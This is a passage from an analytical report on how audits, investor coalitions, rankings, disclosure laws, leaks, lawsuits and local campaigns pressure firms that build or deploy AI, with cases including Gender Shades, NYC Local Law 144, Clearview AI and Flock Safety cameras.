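The improvement was also narrower than the table suggests. IBM recreated the test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence. To make its training data more varied, IBM also collected photographs from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset. Labelling a face as male or female is also a different task from recognising a banned shopper. In 2019 an American government laboratory tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs showed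 the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

In June 2020, during the American protests for racial equality, IBM left the facial recognition market, Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law on the subject, and Amazon stopped police use of its own for at least a year. The protests probably mattered more than the Gender Shades audit, since the audit had not named Amazon. But shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling to the police had cited the audit in a letter, and it may have made the concession easier to win.

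Other tests have mostly had less effect. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators and others. They found that only some audits achieved what their auditors wanted, and that companies fairly rarely changed their conduct. Raji was one of the reviewers, so the review did not come from an outsider hostile to audits. Gender Shades is famous partly because it worked, so it is a poor guide to how much other audits are likely to achieve.

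### Investors who asked for AI principles

In September 2022, the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their contribution to the United Nations' development goals, brought together 32 investors who managed a total of $6.9 trillion. The investors asked 44 technology companies to publish AI principles, the rules a company says it will follow when it builds, buys or uses AI. According to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), 19 of the 44 published their first principles within about a year and a half.

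That is 43%, about twice the rate at which boycotted companies gave in. But the investors asked for a few pages of text, which is about the easiest concession a company can make.

The coalition has since grown to 64 investors and approached 76 companies, of which 52 responded and 31 met the investors. Acknowledging a letter counted as a response, so Amazon and Alphabet are among the 52. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft actively engaged with the coalition.

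The list included roughly 20 companies outside the core technology industries, such as Airbnb, eBay, Netflix and Uber, and many of the deployers were in this group. Most of these companies waited to see what others would do. Netflix, Spotify and the Canadian company Rogers didn't answer, and Uber was the only ride-hailing firm that kept up a dialogue. Some companies argued that AI was not a significant risk in their business, or that standards for it barely existed yet.

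Nintendo has no AI policy, but it talked to the investors, and it keeps new generative AI tools out of its game design. A scorecard that gave points for AI principles would rank it below a company that published principles and used AI everywhere.

### Did the investors cause the change?

The World Benchmarking Alliance described a "clear and consistent correlation" between the companies that investors chose to pressure and those that published principles. It also reported that some companies had said privately that the pressure prompted or hastened their decision to publish. Both findings are some evidence that the pressure worked, though companies have a reason to tell their shareholders that they listen.

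The investors didn't choose their targets at random. After its 2021 ranking, the World Benchmarking Alliance wrote to all 130 companies that had made no commitment to ethical AI. The investors followed up with 44 companies, mostly ones without public principles, so most of the companies they didn't contact had also received a letter. SoftBank and the New Zealand telecoms company Spark took part in the coalition's launch and then published principles, but they were presumably already willing to do so.

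The dates also weaken the claim. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023) lists the 52 companies that had principles by September 2023 and the year each adopted them. Fourteen did so in 2021, twelve in 2022 and five in the first eight months of 2023, so companies were publishing principles at least as fast in 2021, the year before the coalition began its work. Only 17 companies adopted principles in 2022 or 2023, although the Alliance was already crediting 19 with new principles. Six of those 17, including Cisco and Dell, are missing from its 2025 list of every company that investors had tried to engage.

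That leaves at most 11 of the 44 targets, or 25%, that adopted principles. Of the roughly 73 other companies without principles in the 2021 ranking, five adopted some, or about 7%. The 18-point gap is an upper limit on the coalition's effect by September 2023, because some of the 11 may have published before the launch or become targets only later, and investors may have picked companies that were already close to publishing.

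The number of companies with principles rose from 33 to 52, but the ranking also grew from 150 companies to 200. Five of the 19 additional companies were new to the ranking, and four of those five had adopted their principles in 2021. Among the 100 companies that the World Benchmarking Alliance had ranked since 2020, the number with principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021 and 30 by early 2023. This comparison excludes newcomers, but OpenAI released ChatGPT and the European Union negotiated its AI Act during the same period, and either could have prompted companies to adopt principles.

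This suggests the coalition brought forward some announcements, probably fewer than 19. Later comparisons may be harder because the World Benchmarking Alliance (2024) planned to extend the campaign to all 200 ranked companies, which would leave no untargeted group to compare against.

### More principles, little evidence of practice

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) and the January 2026 edition, *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, both report that the number of companies with principles kept growing. The content of the principles did not improve at the same rate.

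| Out of 200 companies | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Principles that mention human rights | 31 (60%) | 38 (53%) | 41 (53%) |
| Assessed AI's effects on human rights | 6 | 16 | 0 (stricter criteria) |

The number of companies that mentioned human rights in their principles rose by seven, so the fall from 60% to 53% doesn't mean that companies deleted those mentions. The total rose by 19, so only about 37% of the net newcomers mentioned human rights. Companies that publish late or under pressure may copy the form of earlier principles and leave out the harder commitments.

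The last row shows zero because the World Benchmarking Alliance asked for proof of comprehensive assessments of the AI that a company develops, buys or uses for the latest edition, and no company supplied it. The zero doesn't mean that 16 companies stopped their assessments either. Even companies that said they did assessments rarely disclosed whom these covered or what they found. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) repeated the finding in July. This looks a lot like the symbolic compliance of boycotted companies that set up committees, though some companies may do more than they publish.

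The best assessment came from a narrower demand by some Microsoft shareholders, who were worried that government agencies were using the company's products to abuse people's rights. Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the firm's findings and recommendations. The World Benchmarking Alliance considers this the only assessment that comes close to its new standard.

New principles are also becoming rarer. Nine companies published their first in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. The total rose by only six, so at least three companies must have left the count, perhaps because of the new criteria. Six of the nine were on the investors' list. One of these six, the chipmaker Analog Devices, had never answered the investors or the ranking's researchers, and another, the African telecoms company MTN, had not answered the investors. So companies can change without replying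 to a campaign, and a correct count of successes doesn't prove that the meetings caused them.

### Rankings repeated over several years

Other groups have also ranked technology companies repeatedly. None of these rankings has a comparison group of unranked companies, so they show how companies' positions changed but not why.

Ranking Digital Rights, a research group, scores companies on their published policies about privacy and freedom of expression. It used the same questions for large platforms in 2022 and 2025, so its scores for those years are easy to compare. Ten of the 13 companies covered both times improved, while X, Apple and the Russian company VK declined, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*. Microsoft scored highest, but only 50%, followed by Alphabet at 49% and Meta at 47%, according to Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*.

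Ranking Digital Rights' press release *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) describes a small rise from a low base as stagnation, with some companies retreating from transparency. That description is fair, but a campaigner who wanted good news could have called the same figures progress. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) singles out the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for disclosing more about how they govern themselves, and reports inertia elsewhere. In June 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (2026) reported uneven progress among 12 telecoms companies that it had last ranked in 2022.

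*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, such as the training data and the computing power used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

The changes in method explain some of this. In 2024 companies could send the researchers reports disclosing information for the first time, which accounted for much of the rise. In 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are hard to compare. But some of the reversal is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Its 2025 score was still 66, up from 25 in 2023.

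Most companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Their decline in openness fits the idea that firms make less effort once they have a good reputation, but their business plans also changed over those years, which could explain the decline equally well.

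Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This goes against the prediction that consumer brands respond more to pressure. The likely reason is that business customers may ask for documentation before signing a contract.

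The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index with a panel of independent experts. The index covers the developers of the most capable models. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said of the 2024 edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody" (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) states its aim more plainly as "creating reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

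In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu got a D+ or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a C+ or a C, while the other five companies, now including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had grades in the D range. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, still a C+ and two Cs, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. Meta's rise from an F resembles that of the poorly rated polluters that improved most, but xAI's grade fell.

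The leading companies' grades improved after 2024 and then stalled, while the companies withdrew some of their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic stayed in first place throughout. An overall grade averages many things, so a company that breaks a promise can still keep its C+ if it runs more safety tests. Campaigners who care about one promise need to track it separately.

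### Why deployers may respond differently

Buolamwini and Gebru needed no permission to test Microsoft's software because Microsoft sold access to it. A supermarket doesn't sell access to its cameras, and its error rate also depends on its own choices, such as how close a match must be. IBM's error rates of 3.5% and 17% for the same software show how much such a choice can change the result. An auditor can therefore find a serious fault in a product without learning how often a particular shop accuses the wrong person.

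Microsoft, IBM and Face++ also had to improve their products in a way their customers already wanted. A campaign against a deployer often asks it to give up a tool it believes is saving money, so c is larger and the deployer gets no better product to sell. Making a face-matching system more accurate might even persuade other shops to install it. Developers also compete on quality in a small market, where a poor result helps a named rival. Shoppers choose a supermarket mainly on price and distance, and few will leave because a competitor's cameras make fewer mistakes.

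The rankings also leave out most deployers. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and the platform edition of Ranking Digital Rights covers 14, whereas thousands of shops, employers and landlords use AI. The investor coalition came closest to covering deployers, but companies outside the technology industry responded to it the least.

Deployers have some influence over developers because they are the business customers who seem to get the most disclosure. Few appear to use this influence. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that companies routinely use AI tools from other firms but rarely make clear how they vet them. Spark is an exception, requiring its staff to assess a vendor's AI for security, privacy and safety before buying it. A campaign could ask a supermarket to go further and require its face-matching vendor to supply error rates by sex and skin colour, measured at the match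 setting the shop uses.

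## How monitors find out which firms use AI

Before a campaign group can name a deployer, it has to learn which firms use which AI systems. An outsider can test a developer's software by buying access to it, but can't buy access to an employer's hiring process, and patients don't see what software an insurer's staff were using when they refused a claim. Shops' privacy notices and police records often show who uses number-plate cameras. For most other uses of AI, the group needs a law requiring firms to publish this information, or a leak, a lawsuit or a reporter. Each of these sources reveals some kinds of firm and misses others.

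### Hiring software in New York

New York City tried to make employers disclose that they use AI. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, an employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor each year to check the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the software to assess them.

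The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can keep using its software as long as it publishes the figure.

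The duties apply only if the software's output counts for more than any other factor, or replaces or overrules human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test. Two firms could rent the same program, and only the one that relied on it more heavily would have to publish anything.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audits and notices in late 2023, during the law's first few months. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits.

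The researchers found no audit on the websites of about 95% of these employers, but that doesn't show how many were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such software, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover its use. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed the notice to candidates, posted the audit on a page that nobody can find, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. Some of these are breaches and some aren't, but an outsider can't tell which applies. The researchers called this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many the law covered.

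The monitors also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. That is a change in practice, but it does not help the firm's applicants in other cities.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, would fall below that line, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken its audit down before the students began looking. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. (The employer may have stopped using the software in New York, in which case it had no reason to keep the audit up.)

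More audits appeared later, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. That is still very few for a city with many thousands of employers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

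The department accepted most of the recommendations but declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a way to find violators without them, or investigate all 17 possible violations. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have little evidence either way, because it relies on complaints and most of them never reach it.

Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A notice that goes only to staff and applicants is less useful to a campaign group than one posted on a public web page, because the group has to find people who received it and are willing to share it.

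### Public registers

A central register would save campaigners from searching hundreds of websites. The EU's AI Act provides for one, a database of high-risk systems such as those used in schools, in law enforcement and to manage workers.

The database will mostly list products, however. Providers have to register each system. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, organisations that use a system don't have to register unless they are public authorities. A provider's entry has to describe the system and list the countries where it is on the market, but not name the buyers. A campaigner in Lyon will be able to find out who sells CV-ranking software in France and which public bodies use it, but not which French supermarkets do. Police, migration and border systems go in a section that the public can't see.

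The list of providers could still be a useful start. Many providers advertise their best-known customers, and a group that knows every provider in a market can read all their customer stories and ask each provider to name others.

None of this is possible yet. In *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, Henning (2026) reported for the news site Euractiv that the European Commission would not set up the register until the second half of 2027. The EU had already postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because governments were late in naming the authorities to enforce them and the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). But the amending law did not change the duty to register, which is in a separate article. Read literally, the law may have required companies to register by 2 August 2026 in a database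 that did not exist.

Campaigners did keep one requirement they wanted, that providers register even systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and the member states confirmed it in the negotiations over the delay, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The requirement matters because, as in New York, firms make the first judgement about whether the rules cover them.

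New York City also has a register of the algorithmic tools its own agencies use, under a different law. The list it published in March 2026 included a record number of tools. The city relies on agencies to report what they use, as City & State (2026) noted in its coverage of another review by the state comptroller. A longer list could therefore mean that agencies used more AI or that they reported it more fully.

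### The Clearview customer list

Leaks expose firms that would never have disclosed anything voluntarily. In early 2020, someone leaked the internal records of Clearview AI to reporters. The New York startup's software matches a photograph of a person against billions of images copied from social media. Its chief executive had said the same month that the product was "strictly for law enforcement".

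BuzzFeed News authenticated the logs and counted only organisations with at least one account and one search. It found 2,228 in 27 countries, which together had run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 were companies. Macy's was a paying customer and had run over 6,000 searches. Kohl's had run more than 2,000 and Walmart nearly 300.

Most of the organisations had only used free trials, which Clearview gave to individual employees, sometimes without their managers' knowledge. Some organisations denied using the software even though their employees had tried it. Southern Methodist University said that its campus police did not use it, then admitted after several more questions that an employee had had a test account. A Home Depot spokesperson said "We don't use Clearview AI", but the logs showed five Home Depot accounts and nearly 100 searches. Bank of America, with more than 1,900 searches,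 said it had never been a client, which may have been true in the sense that it had never paid.

A denial from head office, even an honest one, is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the firm uses a tool. A ban is weak evidence too. Police managers in Raleigh, North Carolina, dropped Clearview after the company failed to comply fully with an audit, but some officers kept using it by signing up for free trials.

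The biggest change came from the vendor, Clearview. In May 2020, while defending a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it told the court that it would close private companies' accounts. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) permanently barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies in the United States. It's unclear how much the leak contributed, since people had already begun suing Clearview. But campaigners would have needed years to win the same result from 200 companies separately, many of which didn't think they were using the software.

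### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Reporters and Microsoft's own staff revealed that the Israeli military used the company's cloud. The military was the deployer and Microsoft was the vendor.

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The system could reportedly handle up to a million calls an hour. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources, including Microsoft staff and Israeli intelligence officials, according to Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* (2025). Earlier that year, Microsoft had looked into whether its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza and said it had found no evidence of this.

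Microsoft announced a review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled those services. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. Microsoft's investigators had looked only at the company's own business records, such as accounts and emails, not at what the ministry had stored.

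A vendor may have no evidence of misuse because it cannot see how customers use its product. A cloud company, for example, may know how much storage a customer buys but nothing about what is in it.

Some staff talked to reporters, and others protested publicly. No Azure for Apartheid had repeatedly demanded that Microsoft cut its ties with the Israeli military, and in August the group's members and supporters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters. A dozen employees lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025). AFSC, a Quaker organisation that supports the campaign, credits the employees with the result in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. Smith's message credits the reporting. Months of protests had not achieved this result,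 and Microsoft withdrew the services within 50 days of the article, which suggests that specific evidence had a large effect. But Microsoft might have ignored an article about a subject that its staff didn't care about.

The concession was narrow. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI for language translation, and organisers were still demanding a complete break a year after the encampment, as KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also mentions press reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud company. If it did, the surveillance could have continued with little interruption.

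In June 2026 Microsoft finished its review and promised tighter checks before it signs national security contracts. It had also opened a portal where staff can report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they choose. The portal could bring problems to light sooner, but it could also mean that fewer of them reach the press, because staff can now report them internally.

### Lawsuits

Someone whose insurer stops paying for care can't see whether an algorithm was involved, but a lawyer can make the insurer answer questions about it.

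In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They alleged that it used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital, then cut off payment even when the patients' doctors disagreed. UnitedHealth, which owns the company that made the program, said the program was only a guide and did not make coverage decisions. A month later patients sued Humana, a competing insurer, over the same program. Monitors could have used these lawsuits to add two insurers to a watchlist within five weeks. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the families argue that it had broken its contract with patients.

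These suits usually build on earlier reporting. The health news site STAT had been writing about nH Predict for months, and a lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, followed a report by the investigative newsroom ProPublica. A suit adds the power to demand documents.

The most useful example for anyone building a list of firms that use AI is the case against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none, sued in 2023, alleging that it screened out applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. In July she ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that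 employers make the hiring decisions. The customer list is what a campaigner would most like to have, but it goes to the lawyers in the case and may never become public.

Court records are useful leads. Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller's staff searched discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and employers that Local Law 144 might cover. But lawyers prefer defendants with money and clients with provable losses, so a small landlord that uses a bad tenant-screening program may never be sued. A company that is sued may spend years denying the allegations, so monitors' lists need to separate firms accused of using AI from those confirmed to use it.

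### Incident databases

Nearly every entry in the AI Incident Database lists an alleged deployer, but in the many entries about fraud with faked voices and videos, the deployer is listed as something like "unknown scammers". Monitors could build a watchlist from the entries about a named business using AI on its customers or staff. Because entries depend on press reports of harm, the database won't include an insurer whose software works as intended and draws no press coverage.

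The databases can also make it unclear who did what. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) gives machine-written reasons for classing the event as an incident, one of which is that the use of Azure "directly led to harm, including lethal attacks". Microsoft's review confirmed parts of the reporting about storage and AI services, but nothing about attacks. The title also names the vendor first, so someone copying names from it could easily list Microsoft as the firm that did the surveillance.

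### Firms missed and firms wrongly named

A monitor's list of firms that use AI can leave out some that do and include some that don't. Suppose a city has 1,000 employers, of which 200 use AI to screen applicants. A campaign group finds 60 of the 200 and wrongly names 16 (2%) of the other 800. Of the 76 firms on its list, 79% use the software, but the list leaves out 140 others that also use it.

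If only 50 of the 1,000 firms use the software and the group's error rates stay the same, it finds 15 of them and wrongly names 19 others (2% of 950). Most of the firms it names don't use the software, because there were fewer users to find. A group that looks for a rare practice therefore needs much better evidence for each name than one that looks for a common practice.

The group could require a second source for each name. If this kept 70% of the correct names and 10% of the wrong ones, the first list would shrink to 42 correct names and about two wrong ones, and the group would miss 158 firms instead of 140. That is usually a good trade, because a firm missing from the list only escapes some pressure for now, while a wrongly named firm can complain to the press or sue, and every other firm on the list can cite the mistake.

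Monitors often name the wrong firms because they define the practice loosely. Cigna said that the system ProPublica described only matched codes and wasn't AI. Home Depot appeared in Clearview's logs in 2020, but Fight for the Future's scorecard gave it a clean grade in 2021. Both records could be correct, because an employee uploading one photograph to a trial account is different from a camera scanning everyone at the door. An entry that gives the tool, the date and the source would be accurate under either definition, while a list headed "uses facial recognition" would have to choose one.

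### How disclosure punishes the honest

The 32 companies whose audits New York City reviewed came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. All 17 possible violations were therefore at companies that had at least tried to comply. Employers that used the same software but posted no audit were not on those lists, so the review missed them.

Publishing an impact ratio below 0.8 also carries legal risk. A rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use it as evidence in a discrimination case, so a lawyer may reasonably advise that not publishing is safer. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer expects publication to cost it $50,000 in bad press and legal risk, not publishing is cheaper unless the chance of a full year's fine is above about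 9%. Few employers would estimate the chance to be that high, because most complaints don't reach the right office.

A watchlist that names only firms that admit to using AI gives other firms more reason not to disclose, because their lawyers can see what happens to companies that do. The list may then get shorter while AI use grows, and campaigners could mistake the shorter list for success.

One remedy is to choose the firms first, as KLD did for its ratings, then ask them all the same question and publish the refusals next to the answers. Fight for the Future's "might" category worked in a similar way. An employer that will appear on the list anyway has less to lose by answering. But most firms ignore such letters. Cornell's researchers got only 26 replies, even with help from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports. The list of firms that didn't answer would be very long, and many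 of them would have nothing to hide.

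## Campaigns against named users of surveillance cameras

Surveillance cameras are visible to the public, unlike software that ranks job applicants' CVs, so campaigners can name deployers without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. In the United States, they have pressed police forces, councils and shops to give up cameras that read number plates. In Australia and Britain, they have pressed shops to stop scanning faces.

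### How the Flock network works

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that photograph passing cars. Software reads each number plate and records the car's make and other features, along with the time and place. In August 2026 the company had over 120,000 cameras in the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. An officer can type in a plate and see where the car has been, or get an alert when a wanted car goes by. Flock also sells an AI search that finds vehicles and people from a written description, according to Stanley's comparison of vendors.

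Each police force chooses whether to let other forces search its pictures, and Flock says that 75% of its 5,000 police customers have joined its nationwide search. A town that joins with ten cameras can search pictures from tens of thousands, and officers a thousand miles away can track its residents' cars. In Texas, deputies used Flock data while investigating a woman they suspected of travelling to have an abortion, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*.

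Some towns didn't know how widely they were sharing their camera data. The City of Berkeley (2026) described another Californian city where a statewide search feature had run unnoticed on 29 of 30 cameras since their installation. More than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches through it. The police chief switched off all the cameras in February 2026, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract. Berkeley's police found that outside agencies had searched its data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", which refer to two federal immigration agencies.

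Volunteers keep a public map of number-plate readers of every make at DeFlock.org. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) puts the number on the map at more than 77,000 in March 2026, and NPR puts it at more than 130,000 by August. Much of that rise may come from volunteers finding existing cameras. A privacy campaigner told NPR that Flock drew so much anger partly because people notice its cameras everywhere once they can recognise them. Police also use facial recognition and software that combines many sources of surveillance. The law professor Andrew Ferguson considers these integrated systems more worrying, but they have drawn almost no large protests.

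### Counting the cities that left

Published counts of local governments that have left Flock range from about 30 to more than 500 because groups counted different things at different times. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 30 in February, and Common Dreams reported 82 cancelled contracts a few months later. In late August, DeFlock's database listed about 100 cities. Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties, 90 of them from August, according to TechSpot (2026). The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over the cameras, counted 284 by October, up from 137 in its *New Database Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (2026).

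| Date in 2026 | Count from | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Michigan Public | at least 30 | Cameras off or contract cancelled since the start of 2025 |
| Mid-year | Common Dreams | 82 | Contracts cancelled since 2021 |
| Late August | DeFlock, in NPR | about 100 | Cameras off, contract cancelled or deal rejected |
| 28 August | Institute for Justice | 137 | Contracts cancelled or not renewed since the start of 2025 |
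| End of August | Secure Justice, in TechSpot | 214 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock since 2021 |
| 22 October | Institute for Justice | 284 | As on 28 August |
| 19 November | Fight for the Future, citing Secure Justice | more than 500 | Contracts cancelled or paused |

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and covers sheriffs and other institutions as well as cities. The Institute for Justice leaves out pauses and any government that switched to another vendor. DeFlock uses a broad definition, but its August total was the lowest of the three, so its volunteers had probably missed many decisions or not yet entered them.

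The growth is real, because the count rose under both of the definitions that groups applied more than once. The Institute for Justice added 147 governments in 55 days (2.7 a day), and Secure Justice added nearly 290 between the end of August and 19 November (about 3.6 a day). At its earlier pace, the Institute's total would have reached about 360 by 19 November. The other 140 or so entries on Secure Justice's list would then be pauses, switches to another vendor, institutions and cancellations from before 2025.

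None of these totals measures the number of cameras, so a village with four counts as much as San Diego. The city's council voted unanimously to shut its cameras off, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), although some members had once supported the programme. Secure Justice also dates each entry by the vote or announcement, which may come well before the cameras are turned off.

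Two early cases show why it matters that someone checks whether a city's cameras stay off. Cambridge, Massachusetts, took down its 16 cameras in October 2025, and the following month Flock's technicians put up two new ones without the city's knowledge, according to Young Americans for Liberty, a group that campaigns against the cameras. The city then ended the contract, as it announced in its *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). Eugene, Oregon, ordered its 57 cameras off in the same month. A resident who checked Flock's transparency page found that the system had captured nearly 8,500 plates in a 30-day period after the order, and the police chief confirmed that one camera had kept recording. Someone checked in both cities, but with hundreds of towns leaving Flock in one season, many will have nobody to do so.

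It is also too early to say how long the exits will last. About three-quarters of the decisions on Secure Justice's list in November dated from August or later. Austin, one of the first big cities to leave, ended its contract in June 2025. In May 2026, its mayor said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree sooner.

### Why so many councils gave in

For most councils, giving up the cameras cost little. Tempe, Arizona, had a contract worth $80,000, according to *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026). The city's monthly audits had found no misuse and its police valued the cameras, but the mayor decided that the risk of misuse was too great. In the concession rule, c was small, and the expected damage fell directly on elected politicians, whose voters can speak at council meetings.

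The pressure also crossed party lines. Cave Creek, a more Republican town near Tempe, dropped Flock three hours after Tempe did. Lago Vista, a Texas town that Donald Trump had won by 20 points, dropped it too. But *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) lists Dunwoody, Georgia, among the cities that kept their cameras.

The Institute for Justice records a reason for nearly every decision. In more than a third of its 90 or so most recent entries, officials pointed to residents' objections or to a loss of public trust. In about five they mainly wanted the money for something else, and only a handful of towns had trouble with their own officers. (Officials may prefer to say that they listened to residents than that they were embarrassed by a scandal.)

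Each town that leaves Flock also makes it easier for the next to leave. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew its contract partly because the system had become "less useful" once other local governments left it. Flock sells access to other towns' cameras, so each departure lowers the value of the product for the towns that stay. A shop that removes its own cameras has no such effect on its competitors. Spillover through the shared network may explain why the monthly figures rose so steeply.

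Campaigners were not the only cause. As the federal deportation drive grew, so did fear that the cameras were supplying data to it. The Washington Post found in August that more than 50 officers had been accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, including some who had tracked former partners. In February, a television advertisement for Amazon's Ring doorbells, in which neighbours' cameras find a lost dog, alarmed many viewers about camera networks, although Flock had no part in it.

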